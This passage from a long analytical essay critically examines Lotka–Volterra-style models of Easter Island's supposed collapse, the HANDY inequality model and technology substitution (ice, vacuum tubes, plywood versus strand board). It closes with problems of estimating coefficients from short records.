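The best evidence against a collapse is genetic. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues sequenced the DNA of 15 people whose remains collectors had taken to Paris in the 1870s and 1930s (*Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, 2024). The remains dated from between 1670 and 1950, but all 15 people had probably been born before the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raids and smallpox reduced the population to about 110. Their genomes matched those of present-day Rapanui more closely than any others.

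A population crash leaves traces in the DNA of later generations. The survivors' descendants share recent ancestors, so certain genetic variants occur together more often than they would in a large population. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues used these patterns to reconstruct how the effective population size had changed. This measures genetic diversity, not the number of people, but its changes are still informative. It was lowest about 800 years before the 15 people studied were born, roughly when settlers arrived, and rose steadily afterwards.

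Several histories could produce the same curve, so the researchers also simulated populations with a second crash, at various dates and of various sizes. The simulations without a second crash matched the real genomes best, and those in which only 10% to 50% of the people survived did not match. A separate test, based on stretches of DNA that people had inherited identically from both parents, excluded only crashes that left 20% or fewer alive. Both tests rule out the popular account, in which the population fell from about 15,000 to between 1,500 and 3,000 in the 1600s, but they could have missed a milder decline.

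Brander and Taylor's simulated population falls to 38% of its peak by 1722. The main test rejects a fall of that size, but it assumed a sudden crash, whereas the simulated decline takes four centuries. The steady rise in the reconstructed population curve is more direct evidence against their model.

Moreno-Mayar and colleagues stress that the genomes provide no evidence about the island's trees. They accept that the island lost its forest, probably through a combination of felling and the rats that came with the settlers. The model is therefore broadly right that the resource stock fell, although its equations don't include the effect of rats.

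The analogy fails in how it links population to forest. In the model, food per person is proportional to the stock S, so the population must eventually fall when the stock runs low. On the real island, people could lose forest without losing food in the same proportion, because burning the palms fertilised the soil for a time, rock gardens later made it more productive, and seafood supplied an estimated 35–45% of the diet.

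### Fitting a history that may not have happened

Brander and Taylor chose their simulation's parameter values with Easter Island's dates and population figures in mind, so its match to several of them at once is less convincing than it looks. Other values would have reproduced a different history just as well.

The height of the peak, for example, depends on the choice of α and φ, which the evidence hardly limits. If α is half as large and φ twice as large, people need the same share of their time to feed themselves and the population grows at the same rate, but it peaks at about 20,000 instead of 10,000, and about 75 years later. Doubling α and halving φ gives a peak of about 5,000.

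The arrival date matters even more. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues place the settlement around 1250, not 400. If the simulation starts with 40 people in 1250 and nothing else changes, there are roughly 2,500 islanders in 1722, within the range that European visitors estimated. The population is still growing then and doesn't peak until after 2000. Whether the model produces a collapse before 1722 therefore depends on when the settlers landed.

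Brander and Taylor had independent reasons for some of their values, such as the palm's growth rate and the slow population growth of other Stone Age societies, and they called the match only "tentative support" for their theory. They sensibly tried to test it further by comparing Easter Island with places where palms grew faster. But this comparison explains why Easter Island was different, and if its population never collapsed, there may have been no such difference.

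Agreement among several models of Easter Island's collapse does not confirm that it happened, because they all took it from the same archaeological account. *Mathematical Model of Easter Island Society Collapse* (2010) starts from a landing around the year 400 and a population peak of about 10,000 around 1300, and treats trees as practically the only resource. SERC's university teaching exercise, *Exploring Easter Island Economics with Excel*, describes Brander and Taylor's model as one that "mimics what is known" from archaeology.

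### HANDY: elites and stored wealth

Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, argued that Brander and Taylor had left out two features of the societies that collapsed: social classes and stored wealth. They divided the population into commoners, who do all the harvesting, and elites, who do none. With C for the number of commoners, E for elites, N for nature and W for wealth, the last two change according to

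N' = γN(λ − N) − δCN

W' = δCN − s(C + κE)

Nature regrows logistically up to a maximum λ, and each commoner harvests it with intensity δ. The harvest goes into a common store, from which each commoner consumes s per year and each elite member κ times as much. The other two equations are births minus deaths for each class. Births are usually 3% a year, and deaths rise from 1% to as much as 7% when the store runs low and everyone consumes less.

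Without elites, the outcome depends on the rate δ. At the best rate, the population levels off at the largest number nature can support permanently. At 2.5 times that rate, it overshoots and then settles at a lower level, and at four times, it booms and crashes endlessly. At 5.5 times, everything collapses for good, because stored wealth keeps people alive and harvesting until nature is exhausted.

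That permanent collapse probably depends on how Motesharrei and colleagues ran the simulation. In the exact equations, nature can shrink close to zero but never reaches it, and it grows back once few people are left. The simulation advanced in one-year steps, and a very large population can remove everything in one step. Treating a tiny remnant of forest as extinct is reasonable, but it is an extra assumption.

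The result about inequality attracted the most attention. In one scenario, commoners harvest at the best rate and elites consume 100 times as much per person as commoners. Society looks stable for about 500 years. Then the elites, who start from almost nothing, become numerous enough to empty the store. The commoners starve first, then the elites, and nature recovers after both have died out.

The death rates make this outcome unavoidable. Commoners start to die faster when wealth falls below a threshold, but with κ at 100, the elite death rate doesn't rise until wealth falls to a hundredth of that threshold. At any level of wealth that keeps the commoner population constant, the elite population grows by 2% a year, so no stable unequal society is possible if both classes have the same birth rate. Motesharrei and colleagues obtained one by reducing κ to 10 and setting the birth rates at 6.5%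 for commoners and 2% for elites.

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, whose work on collapse the study cites repeatedly, criticized these assumptions after reading a draft. In Discover's *Judging the Merits of a Media-Hyped 'Collapse' Study*, he says that "there is no evidence that elite consumption caused ancient societies to collapse". He adds that societies without a hierarchy have also collapsed, and that once the assumptions are in place, anyone can program a model to give the expected result.

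Motesharrei and colleagues wanted a general framework for "thought experiments" about collapse and ways to avoid it, not a reconstruction of any particular society, so they did not need to fit the model to data. The model can show, for instance, how a store of wealth hides a shortage until it is too late to respond. In a later mathematical study, *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026), Tonnelier found that the same parameter values can produce either a stable balance or repeated booms and crashes, depending on the starting point.

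But their abstract also describes the results as "in agreement with the historical record", which is a claim about real societies. They give the Maya as an example of collapse through inequality and Easter Island as one of collapse through the exhaustion of nature. To support the claim, they needed to estimate κ, δ and the death rates for at least one of the societies they name, but they did not.

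## Technologies that share a market

In the Easter Island models, what the land can produce limits growth. For rival technologies, the limit is usually the number of customers, who rarely need two machines for the same job. Each sale of one technology leaves fewer customers for the other, so the competition form of the Lotka–Volterra equations is the natural starting point.

### From crowding to the substitution curve

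Write x for the number of units of an old technology in use and y for the number of units of a new one. In the simplest case, every unit takes up the same amount of room in the market, and both technologies suffer equally from the crowding:

x'/x = a₁ − b(x + y)

y'/y = a₂ − b(x + y)

The left-hand sides are growth rates, so a value of 0.05 means 5% a year. The constants a₁ and a₂ are the growth rates the two technologies would have in an empty market, and b measures how much each unit in use slows them both down. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the crowding term:

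y'/y − x'/x = a₂ − a₁

The left-hand side is now the growth rate of the ratio y/x. This rate is constant, so the ratio grows exponentially. If a₂ − a₁ is 0.2 a year, the number of new units per old unit doubles every three and a half years. As the new technology goes from 10% to 90% of the market, the ratio rises from 1/9 to 9. This 81-fold increase takes ln(81)/0.2, or about 22 years. Going from 90% to 99% takes another 12 years.

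This is the substitution curve of John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric. The new technology's share of the market follows a logistic curve, and the ratio y/x forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Fisher and Pry fitted the curve to dozens of cases, from margarine replacing butter to basic oxygen furnaces replacing Bessemer converters in steelmaking. Utterback, Pistorius and Yilmaz describe this work as purely empirical in *The Dynamics of Competition and of the Diffusion of Innovations* (2018). S. C. Bhargava later linked substitution to competition in *Generalized Lotka-Volterra equations and the mechanism of technological substitution* (1989), showing that several substitution models are "very special cases" of the Lotka–Volterra equations. Morris and Pratt treated them in the same way in 2003.

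The derivation requires equal crowding and a constant difference in growth rates, but not competition, because b can be zero. That is why Brazilian refrigerators and Norwegian bicycles followed the same curve in the earlier example.

The numbers of units contain more information than the shares. With a₁ = 0.3, a₂ = 0.5 and b = 0.005, the old technology alone would level off at 60 units and the new one alone at 100. At a total of 20 units, the old technology grows by 20% a year and the new one by 40%. The old technology's share falls from the start, but its sales keep rising until the market holds 60 units. Two technologies that only harm each other can therefore both grow for years.

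### An advantage that fades with age

The assumption of a constant difference can be tested directly, because it implies that a new product grows exponentially at first. Jin, Song and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* with data on 885 mobile handsets, 126 car models, 2,672 phone apps and 6,399 scientific fields, which replace one another as researchers move between them. The handset records were especially detailed, because a telephone company in northern Europe had logged which phones 3.6 million people used from 2006 to 2014.

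Early growth mostly followed a power law, in which the number of adopters rises in proportion to a power of the time since launch. If the power is 2, adopters quadruple between the first month and the second, then quadruple again by the fourth. With exponential growth, they would quadruple again by the third. The power law fitted better than an exponential or logistic curve for 98.6% of the handsets, 83.5% of the cars, 79.6% of the apps and 74.1% of the scientific fields. In the same tests, the exponential fitted flu outbreaks better, so the tests were not simply biased against it. But only 27% to 38% of the cases in each group passed a stricter test of how well the power law described them.

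In the handset data, the chance that someone switched to a particular phone was proportional to the number of people already using it and inversely proportional to the phone's age, which explains why growth slowed. The number of people switching from one phone to another therefore includes the product of the two phones' numbers of users, as in Volterra's encounter term, but its coefficient halves whenever the newer phone's age doubles. Jin and colleagues attribute this decline to the steady arrival of new models, each of which adds an alternative.

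A handset model is a much smaller unit than a technology. Smartphones as a group could follow a logistic curve against ordinary mobile phones even if no single smartphone did, because a new model adds to the group while making older ones less attractive. The study is strong evidence against constant coefficients for individual products, but for whole technologies it only gives a reason to check that assumption. Some models relax it, such as the flexible logistic model that Bewley and Fiebig designed in 1988. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey, includes their model among the extensions of the logistic curve.

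### Four ways for competition to end

In the general competition form, the two technologies can crowd each other by different amounts:

x' = r₁x(1 − (x + αy)/K₁)

y' = r₂y(1 − (y + βx)/K₂)

K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, α is the effect of the new technology on the old, and β is the effect of the old on the new. An α of 0.5 could mean that half the buyers of a new machine also keep the old one.

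The outcome depends on whether each technology could grow again from a few units in a market full of its rival. When the new technology has reached its carrying capacity, it takes up αK₂ of the old one's room. If that is less than K₁, some room is left and the old technology can't disappear. The same reasoning applies the other way round, which gives four cases:

| | β less than K₂/K₁ | β greater than K₂/K₁ |
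|---|---|---|
| α less than K₁/K₂ | Both survive | The old technology wins |
| α greater than K₁/K₂ | The new technology wins | Either can win, depending on the starting numbers |

Suppose the old technology has a carrying capacity of 100 and the new one 120, and β is 0.6. Only α changes:

| Effect of new on old (α) | Old technology settles at | New technology settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57 | 86 |
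| 0.8 | 8 | 115 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 120 |

The threshold is at α = 100/120, or about 0.83. A small difference in α determines whether the old technology keeps a niche or vanishes, and it may take decades of sales figures to tell which is happening. With α = 0.9 and r₁ = 0.3, the old technology eventually shrinks by only 2.4% a year, halving about every 29 years. During that time it would look much like a technology that had found a lasting niche.

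The Fisher–Pry curve is the case where α and β both equal 1. The technology with the larger carrying capacity then always takes the whole market, so fitting this curve assumes complete replacement. Escobido (2009), in *A Dynamic Model of Competition*, an MIT thesis supervised by Utterback, objects that competition need not drive the loser out, citing mainframe computers, which kept a niche beside the much larger market for personal computers.

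The last of the four cases, where both effects are strong, resembles a contest between incompatible standards. Escobido simulated two identical technologies, each of which harmed the other 1.5 times as much as it harmed itself. One started with 0.11 units and the other with 0.10, in a market with room for 2 units, and the one that started ahead took the whole market.

The growth rates r₁ and r₂ don't appear in the conditions. They affect how fast the market changes and, in the last case, which technology gets ahead. Yet Escobido concludes that a new entrant benefits from growing faster even when the head start doesn't matter, because he writes the equations differently. His coefficient is the product of r₁ and α (or r₂ and β), and he holds that product constant, so raising r₁ lowers α and the technology suffers less from its rival. The two versions are algebraically equivalent. Whether his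 conclusion is right depends on what makes sales grow faster, which neither version specifies.

Nor does a market's path reveal why one technology won. The management researchers Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor distinguish four paths by how quickly the replacement happens:

- Inkjet printers rapidly replaced dot-matrix printers.
- Hybrid and conventional car engines have coexisted for a long time.
- Paper maps seemed safe for years and then quickly lost out to satellite navigation.
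- Barcodes have held off radio-frequency tags.

Adner and Kapoor attribute the differences to the equipment, skills and infrastructure that each technology depends on. Scialla, Patriarca and colleagues (2026), in *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption*, produced similar paths in a simulation that included none of these. In their model, someone adopts a second technology only after enough encounters with it within a limited time, and drops whichever one they use too rarely. All four runs started with the same small group of users of the new technology and differed only in how hard each technology was to adopt and keep, which one people preferred once they had both, and how much people with both taught others.

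The simulation shows that total sales would not be enough to tell whether Adner and Kapoor are right about printers or maps. A flat sales curve for a new product may mean that nobody tries it, or that many people try it and stop using it, and those problems need different remedies. Telling them apart requires records of individual users, including people who use both technologies, whom a count of two separate populations misses.

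### Can one technology prey on another?

In the models described so far, each technology only harms the other. Carl Pistorius and James Utterback argued that this was too narrow. In *Multi-mode interaction among technologies* (1997), they proposed classifying any pair of technologies by the effect of each on the other's growth rate. If both effects are negative, the technologies compete. If both are positive, the relationship is symbiosis. If one is positive and the other negative, the technology that benefits is the predator and the other is the prey.

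In the equations, this only means letting α and β become negative, so that a rival adds room instead of taking it away. The following table uses the carrying capacities from the earlier example and effects of 0.5 and 0.6 throughout, and changes only their signs:

| Relationship | New technology's effect on old | Old technology's effect on new | Old settles at | New settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
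| Competition | Harms | Harms | 57 | 86 |
| New preys on old | Harms | Helps | 31 | 138 |
| Old preys on new | Helps | Harms | 123 | 46 |
| Symbiosis | Helps | Helps | 229 | 257 |

The predator ends up above its own carrying capacity and the prey below its own. Symbiosis raises both populations above their carrying capacities, but if the product of the two effects is greater than one, both grow without limit, which cannot happen in a real market.

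Unlike Volterra's sharks, which die out without prey, the new technology in the table would still settle at 120. The populations also approach a steady level instead of cycling. Escobido made these changes because he knew of no data showing lasting oscillations between technologies and thought that a technology rarely depends on the one it displaces. His exception is a company that sells services over a rival's network. An internet provider that rents telephone lines, for example, depends on the telephone company while competing with it for subscribers.

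Most other cases of "predation" are harder to distinguish from competition. A wolf gets energy from the deer it eats. When a customer replaces a film camera with a digital one, the digital camera's maker gains a customer, but the competition form already accounts for that through the shared limit. The relationship is predation only if a larger number of film cameras makes digital cameras spread faster. Ünver (2008), in *A comparative study of Lotka-Volterra and system dynamics models*, applied the scheme to this market.

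Word of mouth could supply the missing benefit. As *On inverse product cannibalisation* explains, marketing models often separate the influence of a product's own buyers from the influence of its rival's buyers, and the second can be positive or negative. Talk about one brand of phone may persuade people that they need a phone, and some then buy the other brand. The review *Forecasting* (2020) notes that the standard Lotka–Volterra models do not separate these influences. Surveys of buyers could measure them, so that a positive coefficient would do more than describe the sales curve.

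The classification also depends on whether the modeller counts units or market shares. In units, the Fisher–Pry case is pure competition, because crowding slows the growth of both technologies. In shares, the new technology's equation is S₁' = αS₁S₂, where α is now the speed of the replacement, and the old technology's equation is the same with a minus sign. The opposite signs make any successful substitution look like predation. But when only two technologies share the market, S₂ is 1 − S₁, so the right side of the first equation can also be written as αS₁ − αS₁², which has no interaction term, or as 2αS₁ − 2αS₁² − αS₁S₂, which has a negative one. All three forms describe the same curve, so the sign of the interaction coefficient has no meaning unless something other than the share figures determines it.

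The relationship between two technologies can also depend on the indicator used to measure it. In 2011 Sandén and Hillman extended the scheme to six relationships by allowing effects of zero, and *The hybrid dilemma* applies their version to petrol, hybrid and battery-electric cars in the United States. In the simulations, hybrid and battery cars had a mainly symbiotic relationship on indicators of technical development, such as patents and publications. This is plausible, because research on batteries for one kind of car can help the other. On market indicators, including sales, the relationship was mixed and changed over time. The two technologies therefore have no single relationship. Sign conventions also differ between studies, so two positive coefficients mean competition in *The hybrid dilemma* but symbiosis in the work of Utterback and colleagues.

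### Ice from ponds and ice from machines

Ice is the best-known example of symbiosis. In the early nineteenth century, workers began cutting ice from frozen ponds on a large scale and storing it in insulated buildings for the summer. Ice-making machines came into use in the 1860s. Their ice cost far more than natural ice, and their output was tiny compared with the natural harvest, which reached 700,000 tons in Boston alone. The first factories therefore sold ice where natural ice was hard to get, especially in hot places without water transport. By 1879 there were 30 factories in the southern states and five in California.

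According to Utterback and colleagues, machine-made ice tripled the sales of harvested ice. They argue that meatpackers and food merchants could depend on refrigeration once machines covered the shortages of natural ice, and then used natural ice, which was cheaper, whenever it was available. The two products shared the market well into the twentieth century, until both lost most of their customers to the electric refrigerator.

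The mechanism is specific and believable, and it gives good reason to expect that a new technology can enlarge the market for an old one. The sales figures alone are weaker evidence, because cities and the meat trade were growing anyway and nobody knows how much harvested ice Americans would have bought without ice-making machines. An ice factory in Texas that served customers whom northern ice did not reach had no effect on the harvest, and Utterback and colleagues do not estimate coefficients for ice.

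They give vacuum tubes as a second example. Newspapers announced the death of the tube when Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947, but tube sales grew rapidly for at least fifteen years after transistors entered the market. Some products, such as instant-on televisions, used both. These facts again fit symbiosis, but they would also fit pure competition in a market far from full, like the one with 20 units in the earlier example.

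Utterback and colleagues suggest from such cases that technologies tend to begin in symbiosis, pass through a predator–prey phase and end in competition. Ice doesn't follow this sequence cleanly. Harvested and machine-made ice were in symbiosis, but the final competition was between delivered ice and the electric refrigerator. That competition began because a third technology arrived, not because the relationship between the first two changed by itself.

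### Plywood and oriented strand board

The study of building panels is the most detailed test of the proposed sequence. Plywood is made of thin sheets peeled from large, straight, knot-free logs. Demand grew rapidly after the Second World War, but by 1980 suitable trees were scarce and their price had risen by 60% in five years. Manufacturers were already trying waferboard, a weaker panel made from wood chips, in some uses. Oriented strand board, an improvement on waferboard, was made from small, common trees cut into strands and laid in alternating directions. It was cheaper than plywood and, at the same thickness, stronger and stiffer.

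Utterback and colleagues took sales figures for 1964 to 2014 from the timber database of the UN Economic Commission for Europe and the Food and Agriculture Organization. They gave each kind of panel an equation with terms for its own growth, crowding by its own sales, and the effect of the other panel. Yilmaz wrote a program that estimates both the signs and the sizes of the coefficients, and calculated a separate set for each ten-year period, so the coefficients can change only from one period to the next.

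The study reports the expected sequence. The two panels start out in symbiosis, then strand board is the predator and plywood the prey throughout the middle phase, and in the last years they compete. The effects get weaker over time. Utterback and colleagues call the results "impressive" and write that they can't recall seeing similar ones based on data.

The phases are less clear than this summary suggests. In one passage, symbiosis lasts until 1973 and the predator–prey phase until 1999. In another, symbiosis lasts until 1977 and returns at times between 1991 and 2007, well into the supposed phase of competition. Utterback and colleagues note that strand board's effect on plywood was close to zero in those later periods, so the relationship was nearly predator–prey. When an effect is that close to zero, a small error can change its sign and therefore how the relationship is classified.

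A more basic problem with the early symbiosis is that strand board was still under development around 1980, so it can't have helped plywood in the 1960s. The database combines it with waferboard, so the first phase must mostly reflect waferboard, which the industry considered inferior and used for cheap cabinets. Waferboard's sales were small compared with plywood's, which may also explain why the early coefficients are so large. In the equations, the effect on plywood's growth rate is the coefficient multiplied by the rival's sales, so a rival with smaller sales needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect. To add two percentage points to plywood's growth rate, a rival with sales of 0.1 units needs a coefficient of 0.2, while a rival with sales of 10 units needs only 0.002.

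A predator also has to benefit from its prey. Plywood had prepared the market for strand board, which manufacturers cut to the four-by-eight-foot size that builders already used. But a positive coefficient requires that higher plywood sales in a given decade made strand board grow faster, and the study does not explain how they could have.

The model also omits the shortage of large logs, which limited plywood whether or not it had a rival. In a 2026 paper in *Mathematics*, Mustafin criticises Lotka–Volterra models of substitution for often overlooking the scarce inputs that technologies need. If logs became more expensive while strand board was spreading, anyone fitting the equations would attribute the damage to strand board. The equations also leave out a change in building rules. Once the rules specified how a panel had to perform instead of what it had to be made of, builders could use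 strand board in most of plywood's markets.

*Adoption diffusion and substitution of structural wood panels* (1998) models the same products without requiring the relationship between them to change. It treats them as three or four successive generations, each of which spreads among new customers and takes customers from earlier ones. It attributes both the rise and the decline in the market share of southern pine plywood mostly to substitution. The model treats plywood as more than one population, so growth in one kind of plywood may have come at the expense of another.

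### Building booms and changing signs

Most of these panels are used in houses, and house building goes through booms and slumps. In an earlier comparison covering 1964 to 1990, plywood bore almost all of the decline during slumps, while sales of the newer panels grew steadily. Utterback and colleagues noticed that whenever construction declined, the reported relationship changed from symbiosis to predator–prey, and when construction recovered, symbiosis seemed to return. They caution that this match, made after the event, does not rule out other causes or coincidence.

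The building cycle could produce these changes of sign even if the panels had no effect on each other. Suppose that over one decade a recovery in housing raises plywood's growth from −4% to +6% a year, while sales of strand board rise steadily from 10 to 20 units. The equations do not include housing, so if we ignore the crowding of plywood by its own sales, they can fit the improvement of ten percentage points only through the ten additional units of strand board, which gives a coefficient of +0.01. In the next decade housing slumps, plywood's growth falls back to −4% and strand board rises from 20 to 40 units. The coefficient is now −0.005. Strand board appears to have changed from a helper into a predator with a weaker effect, although it had no effect on plywood in either decade.

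The final phase of competition may have the same kind of explanation. That phase includes the collapse in American house building after 2006, which reduced demand for both panels. Utterback and colleagues themselves suggest that strong outside influences could explain why competition grew stronger in the last years.

A modeller could test whether the housing cycle explains the result by adding spending on new housing to both equations and estimating the coefficients again. If strand board's effect on plywood still changed from positive to negative, the housing cycle would not be a sufficient explanation. Utterback and colleagues plot housing investment next to the sales curves, but their equations include only the two panels.

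In 1990 Henry Montrey and Utterback proposed that large swings in the production of a mature product are a sign that a new one is about to replace it. Plywood production did have such swings, and strand board did take over much of plywood's market. But the swings seem to match housing investment, so they may reflect changes in home building more than plywood's coming replacement.

### Do real predators keep their roles?

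Utterback and colleagues argue that a main difference between technology and nature is that relationships between technologies can change. They write that the wolf "will always hunt the deer", whereas technologies can change from partners into predators and then into competitors.

Predators and prey sometimes exchange roles in nature, so a change in the sign of an interaction is no reason to reject the analogy with animals. *Role reversal in a predator–prey interaction* describes such reversals as more common than biologists once believed. According to *Infective prey leads to a partial role reversal in a predator-prey interaction*, sticklebacks may eat young pike, which eat sticklebacks once they grow large enough. *Stage structured prey-predator model incorporating mortal peril consequential to inefficiency* mentions reversals between lobsters and whelks, and between lizards and scorpions.

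A pike's role depends on its size, which a biologist can measure before seeing who eats whom. But for plywood, Yilmaz's program infers the sign of the interaction in each decade from that decade's sales figures, and the equations contain no rule for when the sign should change.

Escobido tried to supply such a rule. He assumed that an effect depends on the size N of the technology causing it:

c = (pN² − qN)/(g² + N²)

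When c is positive, the technology harms its rival. The first term represents what the technology gains from competing aggressively, and the second what it loses by doing so. While N is small, the loss is greater than the gain, so the technology cooperates and c is negative. Above N = q/p, c becomes positive. In one of his simulations, p is 1, q is 1.5 and the carrying capacity is 2, so a technology helps its rival until its own N reaches three quarters of its carrying capacity. He drew on ecological models in which a species can change from helpful to harmful as it becomes more numerous.

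This is an improvement, since the cause of the change is specified in advance. But the prediction does not match the panel data. Sales of the newer panels grew steadily between 1964 and 1990, and a growing technology passes the threshold only once, so its effect on plywood should have changed only once, from help to harm. The reported effect changed back and forth with construction. Either size does not determine the sign, or the reversals come from the housing cycle and have little to do with the technologies. Escobido did not estimate p, q or g for any real product. His thesis concentrates on the form of the equations and leaves data for later work. The formula is also very flexible, because two technologies that follow it can have as many as nine different states of coexistence, compared with one when the coefficients are constant.

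### Explanation or relabelling

A model with constant coefficients cannot fit two technologies that help each other in one decade and harm each other in the next. If the coefficients can take new values and signs every ten years, the model can fit both decades by classifying the interaction differently in each. Utterback and colleagues write that their model "requires no simplifying assumptions", but this flexibility also makes a good fit in each decade weak support for it.

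They write near the beginning, "We do not intend our work to be a forecast", and repeat towards the end that they want consistent scenarios for change. That is a reasonable aim, and a manager who expects every contest to have a loser may learn something from the ice trade. Mercure makes the related point that substitution curves and Lotka–Volterra systems in general are used after the event, because only some cases provide reliable timescales.

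However, Utterback and colleagues go further in the study's advice, suggesting that a burst of growth in a mature product, just as a possible rival appears, may be an early sign that symbiosis will turn into predation and then competition. This is a forecast, even without dates, and it should be tested as one. The test would need a list of mature products with growing sales and new rivals, drawn up before their outcomes were known, and a count of how many later declined. Ice, tubes and plywood can't be used for this test because all three were chosen after their decline was known.

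The framework's strongest claim is that a newcomer can enlarge the market for the technology it later replaces. The ice trade gives a reason to believe this, and historians could check whether meatpackers bought more natural ice after an ice factory opened nearby. The claim that relationships follow a fixed order has much less support. In the plywood case, slides by Utterback and colleagues follow competition with "A New Phase of Symbiosis?", in which manufacturers sell larger wooden parts for entire buildings. If symbiosis can come either before or after competition, it is hard to say what order of events would count against the theory.

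## Estimating the coefficients from short records

Yilmaz's program estimated six coefficients for plywood and strand board in each ten-year period, using only about ten annual sales figures for each type of panel. A close fit shows that the equations can reproduce the sales curves. To learn whether strand board helped or harmed plywood, a modeller also has to know that other coefficients fit clearly worse.

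### Unknowns and observations

Each technology has three of the six coefficients, which describe its own growth, crowding and its rival's effect. The curves also need two starting values. Because the first figure in a record is no more exact than the rest, modellers often estimate these values too, bringing the total to eight.

Fifty years of annual figures for two technologies give 100 numbers, but these can contain too little information to estimate the model's eight unknowns. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto, 2026) requires at least four observations per unknown, which would be 32 here, but uses this rule only as a first filter because the number of measurements is a poor guide to how much information they contain. Each annual figure mostly repeats the one before. For example,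 the number of cars on the road this year is last year's number plus a few percent. Three numbers roughly describe a smooth S-curve: its steepness, its height and the date of its midpoint. Two such curves therefore supply only about six numbers from which to estimate the eight unknowns.

*Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (Karami, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways estimation can fail. A coefficient is structurally unidentifiable if even perfect data would not determine it, and practically unidentifiable if the available data do not.

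The classic predator–prey form can fail the first test. Suppose someone has a perfect record of the prey but none of the predators. With Y standing for by, the equations become

x' = x(a − Y)

Y' = Y(dx − c)

and b has disappeared. Twice as many predators, each half as efficient, would leave exactly the same record of prey. The other three coefficients are structurally identifiable, according to *Exact identifiability analysis for a class of partially observed near-linear stochastic differential equation models* (2025).

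Proxies cause a related problem. If a whaling fleet's tonnage is always proportional to its catching power, the unknown ratio between them only changes the size of k₁. But the ratio may change as the fleet grows, for example if the best captains sail first. *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps* (2026) proves that the predator–prey model is not identifiable when the predator measurements are an unknown function of the predator population, even if the prey are measured directly.

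### Different coefficients, same curve

With noisy data, even coefficients that pass the structural test can be impossible to separate. Take a technology with y units in use and a rival with x units, and suppose that

y'/y = 0.2 − by + cx

Suppose also that both technologies spread at the same pace, so that there are always twice as many x as y. Then these three pairs of coefficients give identical curves for y:

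| Crowding by own units (b) | Effect of the rival (c) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0 | The rival has no effect |
| 0.030 | +0.010 | The rival helps |
| 0.004 | −0.003 | The rival harms |

In each row the growth rate is 0.2 − 0.01y. Only departures from an exact ratio, which real technologies do show, help to tell the rows apart. If those departures are about as large as the errors in the sales figures, even the sign of the interaction remains unknown.

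*Learning Dynamical Systems from Multiple Sparse Datasets* (2026) describes a similar weakness in the predator–prey form. Sets of coefficients with the same ratios a/b and c/d have the same equilibrium and can give similar curves. In the worked example with 20 prey and 10 predators, doubling both a and b does not change the equilibrium but shortens a small cycle from 5.1 to 3.6 units of time. This difference is noticeable over several cycles, but half a cycle of noisy counts may not be enough to detect it.

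*A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) tested the classic form of the equations and found all the coefficients identifiable, with the interaction coefficients the best determined. Animal populations that cycle pass through many combinations of scarce and abundant predators and prey. Technology records cover fewer combinations, because two technologies usually go through one rise and perhaps one fall, and nobody can rerun their history from a different starting point.

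### A ceiling of 100 or 1,000?

The carrying capacity is especially hard to estimate early. Suppose two technologies both start with 1 unit and an initial growth rate of 0.3 a year, and follow logistic curves with different ceilings:

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| 12 | 27 | 35 |
| 20 | 80 | 288 |
| 30 | 99 | 890 |

After eight years the two curves differ by 9%. But the forecaster must also estimate the growth rate, and a slightly lower rate for the curve with the higher ceiling removes most of that gap. With a ceiling of 1,000 and a growth rate of 0.289, the curve also reaches 10.0 in year 8, and until then it stays within about 2.5% of the curve with a ceiling of 100. If the sales figures had errors of 5%, the forecaster could not tell which ceiling was right, even though one is ten times the other.

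*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data contain a lot of information about growth and very little about whatever will eventually slow it. The paper found that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level, and suggests treating them as a lower bound in most cases. It also gives an example in which even perfect early data would not help, because growth continues at full speed until the technology reaches half its ceiling and only then slows, so every curve looks the same up to that point. Something like this could happen when the first buyers are enthusiasts and the later ones are not.

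Karami and colleagues simulated an epidemic with a final size of 20,000 cases and estimated that size from progressively longer records. Of the three parameters, final size was estimated least precisely. With noisy data, its uncertainty sometimes grew as the epidemic began to slow, and it dropped sharply only when the record extended past the peak in new cases. For a product that people buy once, the equivalent record would extend past the peak in annual sales.

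Errors in the ceilings or the interaction coefficients can also reverse the predicted outcome of competition. In the earlier example, changing α from 0.8 to 0.9 turned coexistence into extinction, so an estimate of 0.85 ± 0.1 would not settle whether the old technology survives.

### Where the search begins

The extraction and fishery fits are sensitive to initial guesses because of how a computer searches for the best coefficients. Perissi and colleagues had it start from a first guess and adjust all five numbers to minimize the sum of the squared errors.

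A search of this kind stops when it finds coefficients that fit better than any nearby values, but values further away may fit better still. One remedy is to run the search from many starting points and keep the best result. Karami and colleagues used 30 starting points for each fit.

More starting points don't help when a wide range of constants fits the data almost equally well. Searches then stop at different values, and the data give little reason to prefer one set over another. Sandberg and colleagues found a long, nearly flat valley of this kind when they plotted the errors for different combinations of a curve's ceiling and midpoint. Perissi and colleagues report how well their best curves fit, but not what other constants would have fitted about as well, so it is unclear which of the two problems they had. The order of the peaks is often visible in the figures, but claims about how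 fast fishing capital wears out, or how many fish remain, depend on the constants.

### The aircraft study

*A case against the trickle-down effect in technology ecosystems* (Zhang, Allaire and colleagues, 2019) draws a policy conclusion from estimated interaction coefficients. It tests whether progress in a product also drives progress in its parts, which it calls a trickle-down effect. If so, a government could expect subsidies for electric cars or wind turbines to improve batteries or blade materials.

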